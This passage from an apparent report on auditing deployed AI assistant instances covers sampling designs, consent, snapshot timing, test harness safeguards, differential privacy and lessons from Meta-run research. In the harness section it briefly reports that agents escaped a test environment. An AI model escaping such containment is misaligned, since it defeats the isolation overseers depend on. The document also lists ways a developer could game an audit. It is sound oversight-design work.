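Instances with large memories or their own fine-tuning have probably moved furthest from the base model. Suppose 20,000 of 200,000 instances belong to this heavy group. A random draw of 300 will include about 30 of them. If none of the 30 is an exceedance, the upper bound for the heavy group is still 9.5%. The overall claim that under 1% of all instances are exceedances could also hold even if almost one heavy instance in ten were an exceedance. A separate limit for the heavy group would fix this.

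In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the list into groups and draws from each one separately. The auditor can then oversample a group, which means drawing more instances from it than its share of the list would give. The table shows the upper bounds for three designs if no tested instance is an exceedance.

| Design | Heavy tested | Light tested | Bound, heavy group | Bound, all instances |
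|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | about 30 | about 270 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300, mostly heavy | 200 | 100 | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 300 at random, plus 270 heavy | about 300 | about 270 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Shifting most of a fixed sample to the heavy group weakens the overall result, because only 100 tests then represent the 180,000 light instances. Adding 270 tests instead avoids this but almost doubles the cost.

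When the groups have different sampling rates, the auditor has to weight the results. Suppose that under the third design 6 of the 300 heavy instances are exceedances and none of the 270 light ones is. Six in 570 is 1.05%, which would appear to break the developer's claim. But heavy instances make up over half the sample and only a tenth of the list. The right method, which PCAOB also prescribes, is to project each group separately and add the results:

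- Heavy group: 6/300 × 20,000 = 400
- Light group: 0/270 × 180,000 = 0
- All instances: 400/200,000 = 0.2%

The estimate is well under 1%, but the sample is too small to confirm the claim. If the light group contained 1,600 exceedances, bringing the total to 2,000, the 270 light tests would still miss them all about 9% of the time.

Some instances may be too important to leave to random sampling. The PCAOB advises auditors to examine all such items and sample only the rest. In a test of biological knowledge, for example, the developer could test every instance that a customer had fine-tuned on laboratory data.

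Memory size is an imperfect way to define the heavy group. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can make an agent's stored knowledge drift from the facts, and how an agent can turn a clumsy workaround into a fixed habit. A short memory that software has summarised a hundred times might therefore have changed an instance more than a long one. The definition should ideally also include age, number of summaries and type of memory design. The developer has to record each instance's group in the list before publishing the hash. Otherwise, the developer could move awkward instances to the light group, where each has a 0.15% chance of selection instead of 1.5%.

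### Instances that the developer may not test

Suppose contracts or refusals bar 80,000 of the 200,000 instances. The developer draws 300 from the other 120,000 and finds no exceedance. The upper bound of 0.994% now applies to those 120,000, which means at most 1,192 exceedances among them. The test gives no information about the rest. In the worst case all 80,000 are exceedances, and the bound for the whole is:

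(80,000 + 1,192) / 200,000 = 40.6%

The original claim of fewer than 2,000 exceedances now depends on assuming that no more than 807 of the excluded instances are exceedances. Hospitals, banks and law firms are the most likely to have strict contracts, and they may also have some of the largest memories. If the exceedance rate among the excluded instances were five times the upper bound for the tested ones, the overall rate would be 2.6%. In the worst case, which nobody would expect, every excluded instance is an exceedance and the overall rate is 40.6%. More tests on the other 120,000 instances would barely lower that figure, because the excluded instances account for 40 of the 40.6 percentage points.

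The developer can reduce the uncertainty without opening customers' files by comparing excluded instances with the rest on measures such as memory size, age and use of fine-tuning. If they look similar, the assumption is more plausible, though still untested. The developer should also mark exclusions on the list before the draw. If it discovers an exclusion after selection, it should count that instance as untested. Otherwise, it could drop whichever instance looked worst by finding a problem with the contract.

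### Asking customers for permission

Medical researchers face a similar problem when reusing patients' records. In *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies. In those that asked patients to opt in, 84% of patients agreed overall. In the only study that used both methods, 21% opted in, while 95.6% stayed in when they had to object to be left out. Patients who opted in were more often men and tended to have more education and higher incomes. The researchers caution that the studies varied too widely to support general conclusions. Businesses may also respond differently from patients.

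With opt-in consent at 21%, the auditor could draw from only 42,000 of the 200,000 instances. The volunteers would probably be customers with little stored and little to hide, since a customer that uses its assistant for something improper has a reason not to volunteer.

Giving customers notice and a right to object would leave out far fewer instances. At the rate in that study, 8,800 instances would drop out, still over four times the number of exceedances the claim allows. The worst-case bound would be about 5.3%. The objectors would mostly be firms with lawyers who read such notices, along with anyone who has something to hide. Notice also gives customers time to delete material before the test. Taking the snapshots before sending the notice would prevent this, but the developer would then copy data for the test before customers could object.

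Customers whose contracts include a testing clause accept testing when they sign up and can't later refuse a particular test because of its subject. The sample is still biased, because large customers can negotiate the clause away and older contracts lack it until renewal. In the first years, small and new customers would be overrepresented, and their instances have probably changed least. De Man and colleagues note that asking for consent study by study may lower participation and make it less representative than one broad agreement. However, EU data protection law requires consent to be specific and informed, so a vague clause in long terms of service may not be enough. The clause also can't provide consent for a medical practice's patients, whose details are in the practice's instance.

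The most workable arrangement is probably a contract clause that describes the kinds of test and what data may leave the instance, along with notice to customers and a right to object. The developer would publish the number of objections in each group so that anyone could calculate the worst case.

### When to take the snapshots

Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can now substantially influence the timing of outside assessments. A developer that knows the test week months ahead could postpone a memory upgrade until afterwards or tighten its filters for that week. An unannounced test makes this harder, but an honest developer needs time to prepare its engineers and reserve computing capacity. The two sides could agree on everything except the date, rehearse the procedure, and let the auditor choose the day. The developer would then have perhaps 24 hours to publish its commitment.

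The developer also has to take the snapshots before it knows which instances the seed will select. Otherwise it could trim just the 300 selected memories before copying them. If it snapshots all 200,000 instances first and puts a hash of each snapshot in the committed list, it would have to trim them all. Taking and hashing this many snapshots is practical for stored memories. At an assumed average of 50 megabytes, 200,000 of them would take 10 terabytes, which the laptop in Karamuk and colleagues' tests could hash in under seven hours. Fine-tuned weights would take much more storage. Colorado can leave three days between manifest and seed because the ballots are in sealed containers, and the people who retrieve a selected ballot check the seal. The published hashes would similarly reveal changes to the snapshots.

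Another option is for the developer to commit to a set of snapshots every week and for the auditor to choose a past week at random. Preparing for a particular date would then be pointless, because any week might be chosen. This would also help with the risk that a single week is untypical. The PCAOB recommends selection methods that can reach the entire period under audit, and the European Commission's rules require each platform audit to start where the previous one ended. However, the developer would be keeping material that customers had since deleted, so four weeks of copies may be more acceptable than a year's.

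Even careful snapshots describe the instances only on the date they were taken. If another 0.5% of instances crossed the 55% line each month, an upper bound of 1% would become about 2% after two months. A single draw can't show how fast instances are crossing, but testing 100 instances each month instead of 300 once a quarter would help. After three months without an exceedance, the upper bound on the average rate for the quarter would still be 1%, although each month's bound alone would be 3%. If the rate jumped to 5% in the second month, that month's 100 tests would have an over 99% chance of including at least one exceedance.

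Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include the conditions under which they remain valid and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. In the invented example, the finding could expire when the developer releases a new base model or the heavy group grows from 20,000 instances to 30,000. It should also expire if the memory design changes, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that the effect of accumulated memory on safety differed substantially between memory designs.

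## Running the tests and returning totals

Once the auditor announces the seed and releases the 100 items, the developer knows which 300 snapshots to test and has perhaps 48 hours to test them. The developer's staff run the test on its computers, and the auditor receives only a completed report form. The form therefore needs enough detail for the auditor to spot a faulty run without seeing any customer's files.

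### One run, step by step

*The Data Airlock* (Rolan, Dalins and Wilson, 2022) describes the closest published design, a police system that let university researchers train software to recognise child sexual abuse images without seeing them. Researchers upload their code through a website. Police staff read the code for anything that could carry data out, then sign a hash of it on a separate computer. The secure server checks the signature, opens an isolated workspace with one-time access to the data, runs the code and destroys the workspace. Staff then inspect the results before releasing them. A developer could run an auditor's test in much the same way, but would need extra precautions because an assistant can take actions and retain information.

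The developer first checks the snapshot against its published hash, then makes a working copy, or clone, to test, so that the snapshot stays unchanged for any later re-run. The usual fault is an incomplete clone. Many assistants find their notes through a search index, and if an engineer copies the notes but not the index, the instance will behave like the base model. Scores would then cluster around 40%, which is also the result the developer hopes to report. The form should therefore include how much text instances loaded from memory per task. A figure near zero for the heavy group would reveal the fault.

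The developer then cuts the clone off from the outside world, since a customer's assistant may be able to send email, change bookings or pay invoices. Engineers can replace each connection with a stand-in that accepts the request, returns a plausible reply and does nothing else. They should also block network access at a point the assistant cannot reach, because OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026. If a connection stays open, the first sign will probably be a complaint from a customer, and the problem will not appear in the report. Blocking too much is easier to detect. If the engineers also block the Python tool that the specification allows, the base-model controls will fail the same tasks as the clone.

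Memory has to be read-only during the test. Otherwise the assistant will save notes on early tasks and use them on later ones, and memory of that kind raised scores by around 50 points in Huang and colleagues' experiment. To detect this, the harness can give each instance the tasks in a different random order and compare scores on the first 20 positions with scores on the last 20. Across 300 instances each group contains 6,000 answers, so chance alone would produce a gap of only about 0.9 points, and a 3-point rise would be strong evidence that notes were carrying over. Writing notes back to the live instance would be worse, because the customer's assistant would then hold notes on 100 tasks about, for example, attacking computer networks, and the customer could read the auditor's secret items. At the next test, that instance would probably do better on repeated items than on new ones.

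The developer should mix the 20 base-model controls in with the customers' clones, so that a server problem halfway through affects both. But the controls would still look normal if only the customers' clones ran on a cheaper set-up, such as one with lower-precision weights. The light group provides a second check. If its instances perform like the base model, the average of 270 of them should vary by only about 0.3 points. An average of 37% would need an explanation, though the cause could be innocent, such as irrelevant notes distracting the model.

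The invented specification calls for one full run with safety filters on and one with them off. If an engineer forgets to switch the filters off, the two runs will produce nearly the same number of refusals, which would be suspicious in a test of dangerous capabilities.

Customers' stored preferences affect how an assistant answers, which can cause scoring errors that the controls do not reveal. If a firm has told its assistant to reply only in German or to put every answer in a formal letter, for example, the scoring program could mark correct answers as wrong. The form should have separate counts for wrong answers and answers the program could not read.

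Heavy instances probably crash most often because they load more text. Leaving crashed tasks out of the score would raise it, just as dropping cheated tasks does. The developer could also drop the whole instance. Either omission will show if the developer has to account on the form for all 300 instances and all 30,000 tasks in each full run.

The harness logs the time, model version, settings and outcome of each task, and the developer can sign the log so that later changes can be detected. Transcripts contain passages from customers' files, so they stay with the developer. The developer should delete each clone as soon as its run ends, because a forgotten clone is an extra copy of a customer's files. It should keep the snapshots and logs until the auditor has finished checking, because deleting them early would make it impossible to re-run the tests. The totals would not reveal either mistake,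 so the form should ask for deletion dates. A program adds up the results, and someone checks the form for customer data before returning it.

If every task reached the specification's limit of 200,000 tokens, the two runs together would use 12 billion tokens, plus the text loaded from memory. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, those 12 billion tokens would cost $60,000, though many tasks would finish well below the limit.

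### The pilot at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

Software that sends an outsider's analysis to a company's data has already been tried on real platforms. In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack. Governments and online companies then made the Christchurch Call, a commitment to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. In 2022 the Call started the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, which worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to let outside researchers study how platforms recommend content. In the first phase, which ended in November 2023, four researchers studied records from LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion.

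Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how this worked at Dailymotion:

1. Dailymotion loaded its data onto a secure server running OpenMined's software, PySyft.
2. It gave the researchers mock data, made to resemble the real records, so that they could write and test their code.
3. The researchers submitted a question, their code and an explanation of what the code would do.
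4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run on the real data.
5. The researchers received the answer and never saw the records.

According to OpenDP, whose software the pilot used, each of the roughly 70 million rows in LinkedIn's dataset represented the post at the top of a user's feed in one session. To protect privacy, LinkedIn required the researchers' code to add random noise to its answers, and its data managers decided how much privacy loss to allow for each query. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dailymotion, which supplied 10 million records, relied on manual approval of every query instead. However, *OpenMined*, an entry in the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques, describes the answers from both companies as protected by noise.

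In the pilot, Wagh and colleagues found that the technology, finance and legal sectors' share of LinkedIn activity was two to three times their share of US employment. At Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of the main algorithm's recommendations, compared with 25% for the top 10% of posts at LinkedIn. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Most of Wagh's co-authors work for OpenMined and so have an interest in the software's success, but they acknowledge that the mock data sometimes misled the researchers. It was smaller and cleaner than the real data, which had many outliers, so the researchers had to send further queries to learn what the real data looked like.

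An auditor would face the same difficulty with customers' instances. A harness that works on an invented assistant with 50 tidy notes may crash on one with ten years of correspondence, so the practice instances should include some very large and messy ones. The DataLad Handbook's *Collaborations on sensitive data with remote analyses* describes a similar workflow using general-purpose tools and suggests keeping one example data point that is always open to outsiders. For an audit, this could be a complete instance belonging to the developer's own staff, if they agree. Mock instances can help find faults, but their results could not replace results from real ones, because *Access Denied* (2025) found that even advanced methods for generating synthetic data systematically hid disparities between groups.

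The pilot analysed existing records, whereas a capability test has to run an AI system on new tasks. The pilot also relied on companies that had agreed to take part. They could approve or refuse every question, supplied the data, and controlled the machine it was on. PySyft protects a company's data from the researcher, but it did not give the researcher proof that the data was complete. Beers and Toner mention future checks that would stop a company from deleting records or swapping in a different model. In the invented example, the developer could run the auditor's approved program on 300 copies of the base model and return correctly formatted results.

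### Why an average is the wrong summary

Suppose the 300 instances score 42% on average, 2 points above the base model. Every instance might have gained 2 points, or 12 might have gained 50 points and the other 288 none, since 12 × 50 = 300 × 2. In the second case, 4% of the sample would have a true score of 90%, far above the tolerated 55%, and the developer's claim of under 1% would be false. The table compares what an auditor could learn from different totals, allowing for chance variation on a 100-item test.

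| Total | All gain 2 points | 12 gain 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 42% | 42% |
| 95th percentile | about 50% | about 52% |
| 99th percentile | about 54% | over 90% |
| Instances above 55% | about 1, by luck | 12 or slightly more |

A percentile is the score below which a given share of instances falls. The 95th percentile hardly differs between the two cases because the 12 changed instances all lie above it. Checking a claim about 1% of instances requires a total that measures the top 1%.

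Counts of scores above fixed thresholds are usually better to report than percentiles. In a sample of 300, the 99th percentile is roughly the third-highest score, so publishing it discloses one customer's result. Counts above 47%, 55%, 70% and 90% give the auditor nearly the same information. The count above 47% is also the number of instances that need a longer second test.

| Total to demand | Fault it can expose |
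|---|---|
| Instances drawn, completed, failed and excluded | Instances that someone dropped |
| Tasks solved, wrong, refused, cheated on, crashed and unreadable | Crashes that someone left out, filters left on, scoring errors |
| Instances above each threshold, under each scoring rule | A few large gains behind a small average |
| Averages for the customers' instances and the controls | Different serving settings |
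| Text loaded from memory per task | Memory switched off or only partly copied |
| Success rate on the first and last 20 tasks | Notes carrying over between tasks |

The auditor should ask for most of these separately for the heavy and light groups. If 10 of the roughly 30 heavy instances crashed and none of the light ones did, a combined crash rate of about 3% would not show that all the crashes were in the heavy group. The averages are still useful for finding faults in the set-up.

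### How several totals can expose one customer

More detailed totals also reveal more about individual customers. Suppose the developer reports one exceedance among the 300 instances, then corrects the list by removing a hospital that should not have been on it and reports none among the remaining 299. Anyone who knows that the hospital was removed can conclude that its instance was the exceedance.

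One common defence is to publish nothing about small groups. In an experiment by Wagh and colleagues, 1,000 computers represented people contributing their sleep scores, and the software returned an average only if at least 500 took part. A minimum size would not protect the hospital, because 300 and 299 are both large groups.

Differential privacy does protect against this kind of subtraction. It adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if any one customer's result were different. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of 300 results that differ in only one instance. A method M for producing answers is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers S:

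P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 1, changing one customer's result can make any answer at most 2.72 times as likely. With ε = 0.1 the factor is only 1.11, so the answer reveals very little about any one customer.

The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to meet this definition for a count. It adds a random number x drawn from a distribution with density:

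(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε

Δ is the most that one customer's result can change the answer. For a count of exceedances, Δ is 1, because one instance either exceeds the limit or does not. Changing one result moves the centre of the distribution by at most 1, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b, or about 1.4 at ε = 1.

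This calculation assumes that each customer has one instance. If a firm has ten instances in the sample and the developer wants to protect the firm as a whole, Δ becomes 10 and the standard deviation rises to 14.

Privacy loss also adds up. Ten counts at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1, so a long report form must either use more noise or give less protection. The total loss allowed is called the privacy budget. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a marketing analysis system with a dedicated service that enforces this budget. If scores are sorted into bands that do not overlap, changing one instance's score can only move that instance from one band to another, so a full set of bands uses no more of the budget than two separate counts.

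### Why noise hides rare exceedances

Differential privacy works well for questions about large groups. Apple used it to check whether its digital ID feature treated different groups of users fairly, according to Partnership on AI, a non-profit that discloses a relationship with the company. *Access Denied* found that totals protected this way still gave accurate measures of disparities between groups. At LinkedIn, an error of one or two in a count of millions would make no difference.

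In the invented example, the important counts are zero and one. With ε = 1, someone who guesses whichever of the two is closer to the noised answer will be wrong 30% of the time. The table gives this error rate for other values of ε.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of confusing zero and one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 48% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 4% |

The noise has little effect on the average score. One instance's score can change the average of 300 by at most a third of a point, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. The noise has a larger effect on the count of exceedances, which matters most to the safety claim, than on the average, which is the least informative total for that claim. A large problem would still be visible. If 12 instances were exceedances, the chance of a noised count below 6 would be about 0.1%.

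Noise also weakens the 95% upper bound on the exceedance rate. If a share *p* of instances are exceedances, the chance of a noised count of zero or lower at ε = 1 is:

½ × (1 − 0.632*p*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is 1.2%. A noised count of exactly zero therefore does not support the claim that *p* is under 1%, although a true count of zero narrowly does. With 364 instances, a noised count of zero would support the claim, but half of all noised counts would be above zero even if there were no exceedances.

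The auditor therefore has to set ε in the test specification. In the pilot, LinkedIn's data managers set it, which is reasonable for research on how posts spread. But a developer under test could cite privacy to justify ε = 0.1, and a sample with ten exceedances would then look much like one with none.

### An alarm for closer inspection

The developer could publish the noised count and give the auditor the exact one in confidence. If the auditor should not have every exact total either, the two sides can agree that the developer must notify the auditor whenever the true count is above zero, without naming the customer or giving the instance's code.

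An exact alarm is not differentially private, because even its absence would reveal that no tested instance exceeded the limit. Noise would make the alarm nearly useless for detecting a single exceedance. At ε = 1, an alarm that missed only 7% of single exceedances would also go off 82% of the time when no instance exceeded the limit. It seems reasonable to accept the small loss of privacy if only the auditor receives the notice and the customers' contracts mention it.

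The inspection can proceed in stages so that nobody outside the developer reads a customer's files unless it is necessary:

1. The developer runs a longer test with new items on the same snapshot. This is the obvious first step, because an unchanged instance can score above 55% by luck.
2. If the score stays high, the developer looks for the cause by removing parts of the stored memory from fresh clones and testing them again. If a single note were responsible, halving the memory each time would find it among 1,000 notes in about ten rounds.
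3. The developer asks the customer whether the auditor may read the notes in question. If the customer refuses, the instance remains an exceedance in the auditor's records.

Secrecy about the sample allows a larger ε. If readers of the report do not know whether a given customer was in the sample, the protection for that customer is stronger than the noise alone provides. When the developer tests a randomly chosen share *q* of all instances, the effective ε is:

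ln(1 + *q*(e^ε − 1))

If the developer tests 300 of 200,000 instances, *q* is 0.0015, and a count with ε = 5 has an effective ε of only 0.2. The noise at ε = 5 would make a reader confuse zero and one only 4% of the time. If the developer oversampled the heavy group and tested 300 of its 20,000 instances, the effective ε for that group would be about 1.2. Sampling doesn't lower ε against anyone who learns that a particular customer was in the sample, so for them it is still 5. The auditor may know the codes, but the developer must not reveal which customers they belong to.

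Noise also lets a dishonest developer blame chance for a false total. If the true count is 3 and the developer reports 0.2, the auditor cannot rule out that the noise caused the difference. The developer could also generate noise repeatedly until it got a low number. To prevent this, the developer can publish a hash commitment to a secret random number before the run, and the auditor can supply a second number afterwards. The harness would calculate the noise from both, so the developer could not control the noise, and the auditor could not subtract it without the secret number. A third party who later saw the secret number and the exact count could confirm that the developer had added the right noise, but not that the exact count was true.

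## Two cases where a company ran outsiders' research on its users

The auditor still has to trust the developer's records and the system behind them, however carefully the developer adds up the results. Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) has twice asked outside researchers for this kind of trust. In 2020 its staff ran experiments on users that academics had helped to design, and from around 2019 it supplied researchers with a large dataset through a body called Social Science One. Both cases concern news feeds and user data rather than tests of what an AI system can do, but they are useful evidence about developer-run tests because outsiders later found a serious problem in each.

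### How the election study divided the work

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study examined whether the two platforms affected people's political attitudes. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 more researchers. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. The division of labour below combines Wagner's account, from an interview in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), with the description of the experiment reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023).

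| Part of the work | Academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and design | Control of the research design | Helped shape it; could refuse on privacy or legal grounds |
| Raw user data | No access | Held the data and ran the analyses |
| Analysis | Final say on the plan; checked the code | Worked on the code |
| Papers | Final say on the text | Co-authors, with no right to block publication |
| Money | Took none from Meta | Paid for the study |

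The academics could have had the raw data by becoming temporary Meta employees, but they wanted no financial tie to the company. They could watch an analysis run on a Meta researcher's shared screen. In the pilot at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, by contrast, the outsiders' own code ran on the companies' data.

The academics also pre-registered their analyses, meaning they filed a dated plan before the data were available. If anyone later searched the results for a convenient comparison and presented it as the original question, the change would be visible.

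### What the 2023 papers found

The first four papers appeared in July 2023, three in *Science* and one in *Nature*. Nyhan and colleagues tested whether Facebook divides people by surrounding them with those who agree with them. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook showed some of the 23,377 participants less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. This content made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had named in advance, such as hostility to the other party, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

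Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, showed some users the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content than users with an algorithmically ranked feed. Another experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of some of its roughly 23,000 participants (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Removing them did not change polarization, but the participants without reshared posts knew less about politics. In the fourth paper, the team found that liberals and conservatives saw markedly different political news, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) by CSMaP, the New York University centre that Tucker co-directs.

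Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. Wagner thought parts of his statement went further than the papers did, and *Science* also objected to it. The academics had insisted that Meta hold the statement until the papers were out, and Meta agreed.

### "Independence by permission"

Wagner attended 350 online meetings, carried out 41 interviews and read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that he also found Meta had mostly kept its promises. He nevertheless advised against using the project as a model. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* quotes him as writing that "independence by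 permission is not independent at all".

One reason was that the academics learned only what they knew to ask about. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One academic team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused to supply it for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

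Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers told Wagner that the feed experiments were the least likely to show large effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. There was an innocent reason for this, since experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data. The order still mattered because the early headlines largely cleared Facebook and the other papers came slowly. In 2024, a year after the first four papers, only one more of the 16 promised had appeared, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, which reported a later experiment from the project, also found no detectable effects, so the early papers were probably not a misleading selection of the experiments.

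Meta's control over which experiments to run may have mattered more. Some of the academics wanted to test whether new versions of the feed reduced polarization, but Meta only allowed experiments that removed or reduced features people already used. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes an independent experiment on 4,965 users of the social network X. The ranking algorithm's influence on their views persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. If Facebook's algorithm had a similar lasting influence, switching it off for three months would not have revealed that influence. But X in 2023 was a different platform from Facebook in 2020, so the comparison cannot settle what Facebook's feed does.

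### The feed changed during the experiment

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out a problem with Guess and colleagues' control group. Around the election on 3 November 2020, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group, which Guess and colleagues compared with users of a chronological feed, therefore had a feed with emergency restrictions for part of the experiment.

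Guess and colleagues reported that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9% lower on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset to track views of news from more than a thousand outlets over the surrounding year. The untrustworthy share fell by about 24% between 3 November and 8 March. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

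A rough calculation suggests how large that part could be. Of the experiment's 91 days, 51 fell on or after 3 November. If the changes cut the untrustworthy share by 24% on those days and had no effect on the chronological feed, they lowered the algorithmic feed's share over the whole experiment by about 13%. Without them, that share would have been about 32% below the chronological feed's, instead of 40.9% below. The true correction might be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and a surge in election rumours could have hidden some of the changes' effect.

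Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so the result is probably sound for the feed as it was that autumn, but it did not ensure that the feed was typical. Pre-registration did not help either, because it restricted only the researchers, and Meta's engineers could still change the feed.

The dates of most of the changes are still not public. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*, describes 12 of the 63 changes, using a leaked congressional memo that he helped write. Meta withdrew some of them on 30 November or in early December and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The control feed may therefore have changed more than once during the three months. Meta gave the congressional committee a full list with dates, but the committee did not publish it.

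According to Jackson, the researchers stood by their methods and results and said they had always described the findings as more complicated than Meta suggested. Guess and colleagues had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta's main defence of the project came before the critique, in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), where the company said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout", but even complete freedom to analyse the data would not have made the feed a normal one.

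*Science* published the critique with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to the press report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors wanted a more prominent caveat than a letter to the journal would provide.

The argument then widened to whether the academics had depended too much on Meta's own categories. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, who co-wrote the study, rejected a claim that they had let industry control the coding of variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that research based on a platform's classifiers is hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the break-glass changes.

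The academics had the final say over the analysis, but Nyhan and colleagues used an internal Facebook classifier to estimate each user's politics. A small correction to the paper illustrates the risk of relying on the company's data (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Author Correction*). One supplementary table included a variable that was supposed to record breaches of Facebook's policy on coordinated fake accounts, but it did not reflect how Facebook enforced that policy. The researchers removed the row, and nothing else in the paper changed.

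### The dataset that left out half of US users

Facebook, a group of foundations, and scholars from Harvard, Stanford and other universities founded Social Science One in 2018 to give researchers data that could not identify individual users, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Collaborative Models for Understanding Influence Operations* (2020). The main dataset covered every web link that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. It gave each link's views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by users' country, age, gender and political leaning.

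The US figures left out the users whose political leaning Facebook could not detect, about half of its US users. Alba (2021) reports in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that academics had used the data for two years before the error became public.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino in Italy found the error in August 2021. *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (Tech Newsday, 2021) reports that he noticed the data did not match Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report, which covers its most popular content. He told Facebook, which announced the error on 10 September and apologised. *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* (Slashdot) reports that at least 110 researchers had received the data. They probably missed the error for so long because they had totals for each link but no list of users to count.

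Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note*, measured how the error affected one of their own published papers. In July 2021 they had reported that the dataset exaggerated the share of clicks on Facebook that went to fake news, because it left out links with fewer than 100 shares. The share was 10% in the dataset, about four times the 2.5% they found in a separate panel from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. With corrected data it was 7%, about three times the panel's figure, so their main conclusion still held. The error might have affected papers about people with no strong politics more, since the dataset had left out those users in particular.

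There was also an earlier clue in the 7% that Allen and colleagues got when they applied the 100-share rule to the Nielsen panel, compared with 10% from the Facebook dataset. Their original paper left open whether something else, such as the difference between phone and desktop use, explained the gap. The corrected Facebook dataset also gave 7%.

The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests an honest mistake. Even so, according to Alba, a researcher named Buntain said that he and his colleagues should have demanded more proof that the data were valid.

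### Lessons for a capability test

In the invented example, the developer could make an honest mistake like Facebook's when it compiles the sampling frame. Suppose the program that sorts instances into heavy and light groups skips any instance with no recorded memory size, and so leaves out 80,000 of the 200,000. The checks on the draw would still pass, but counting how many instances have each field blank would reveal the error.

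Giglietto found Facebook's error by comparing the data with figures that the company had published for another purpose. An auditor can do the same if the developer has told investors or regulators how many customers use its memory feature. Figures that the developer prepares for the audit are a weaker check, because the same faulty program could produce both those figures and the data. Being able to correct the data also helped. Facebook supplied a full version, so Allen and colleagues could measure how much their result changed. A developer can supply corrected data for an audit only if it keeps the snapshots.

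Suppose the developer tightens its safety filters for two weeks after an incident without disclosing the change, and the test falls in those two weeks. If the filters lower scores by 10 percentage points, an instance that would normally score 60% has only about a 14% chance of exceeding 55% on the 100-item test, instead of 82%. The developer's report would be accurate, but only for those two weeks. An unannounced test date is a good defence against a developer that prepares for the test, but the date could fall in an emergency period by chance. Meta appears to have changed its feed because of the election, and there is no public evidence that it did so to influence the study.

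The base-model controls would expose a filter that affected every instance, but they might miss one that reacts only to stored memories. The election study lacked a dated list of changes to the system. An audit should require one, covering perhaps three months before and after the test. Meta compiled a list for Congress, which suggests that a large company can produce one. If an audit's list shows a temporary change, the developer can test the same snapshots again under the usual settings.

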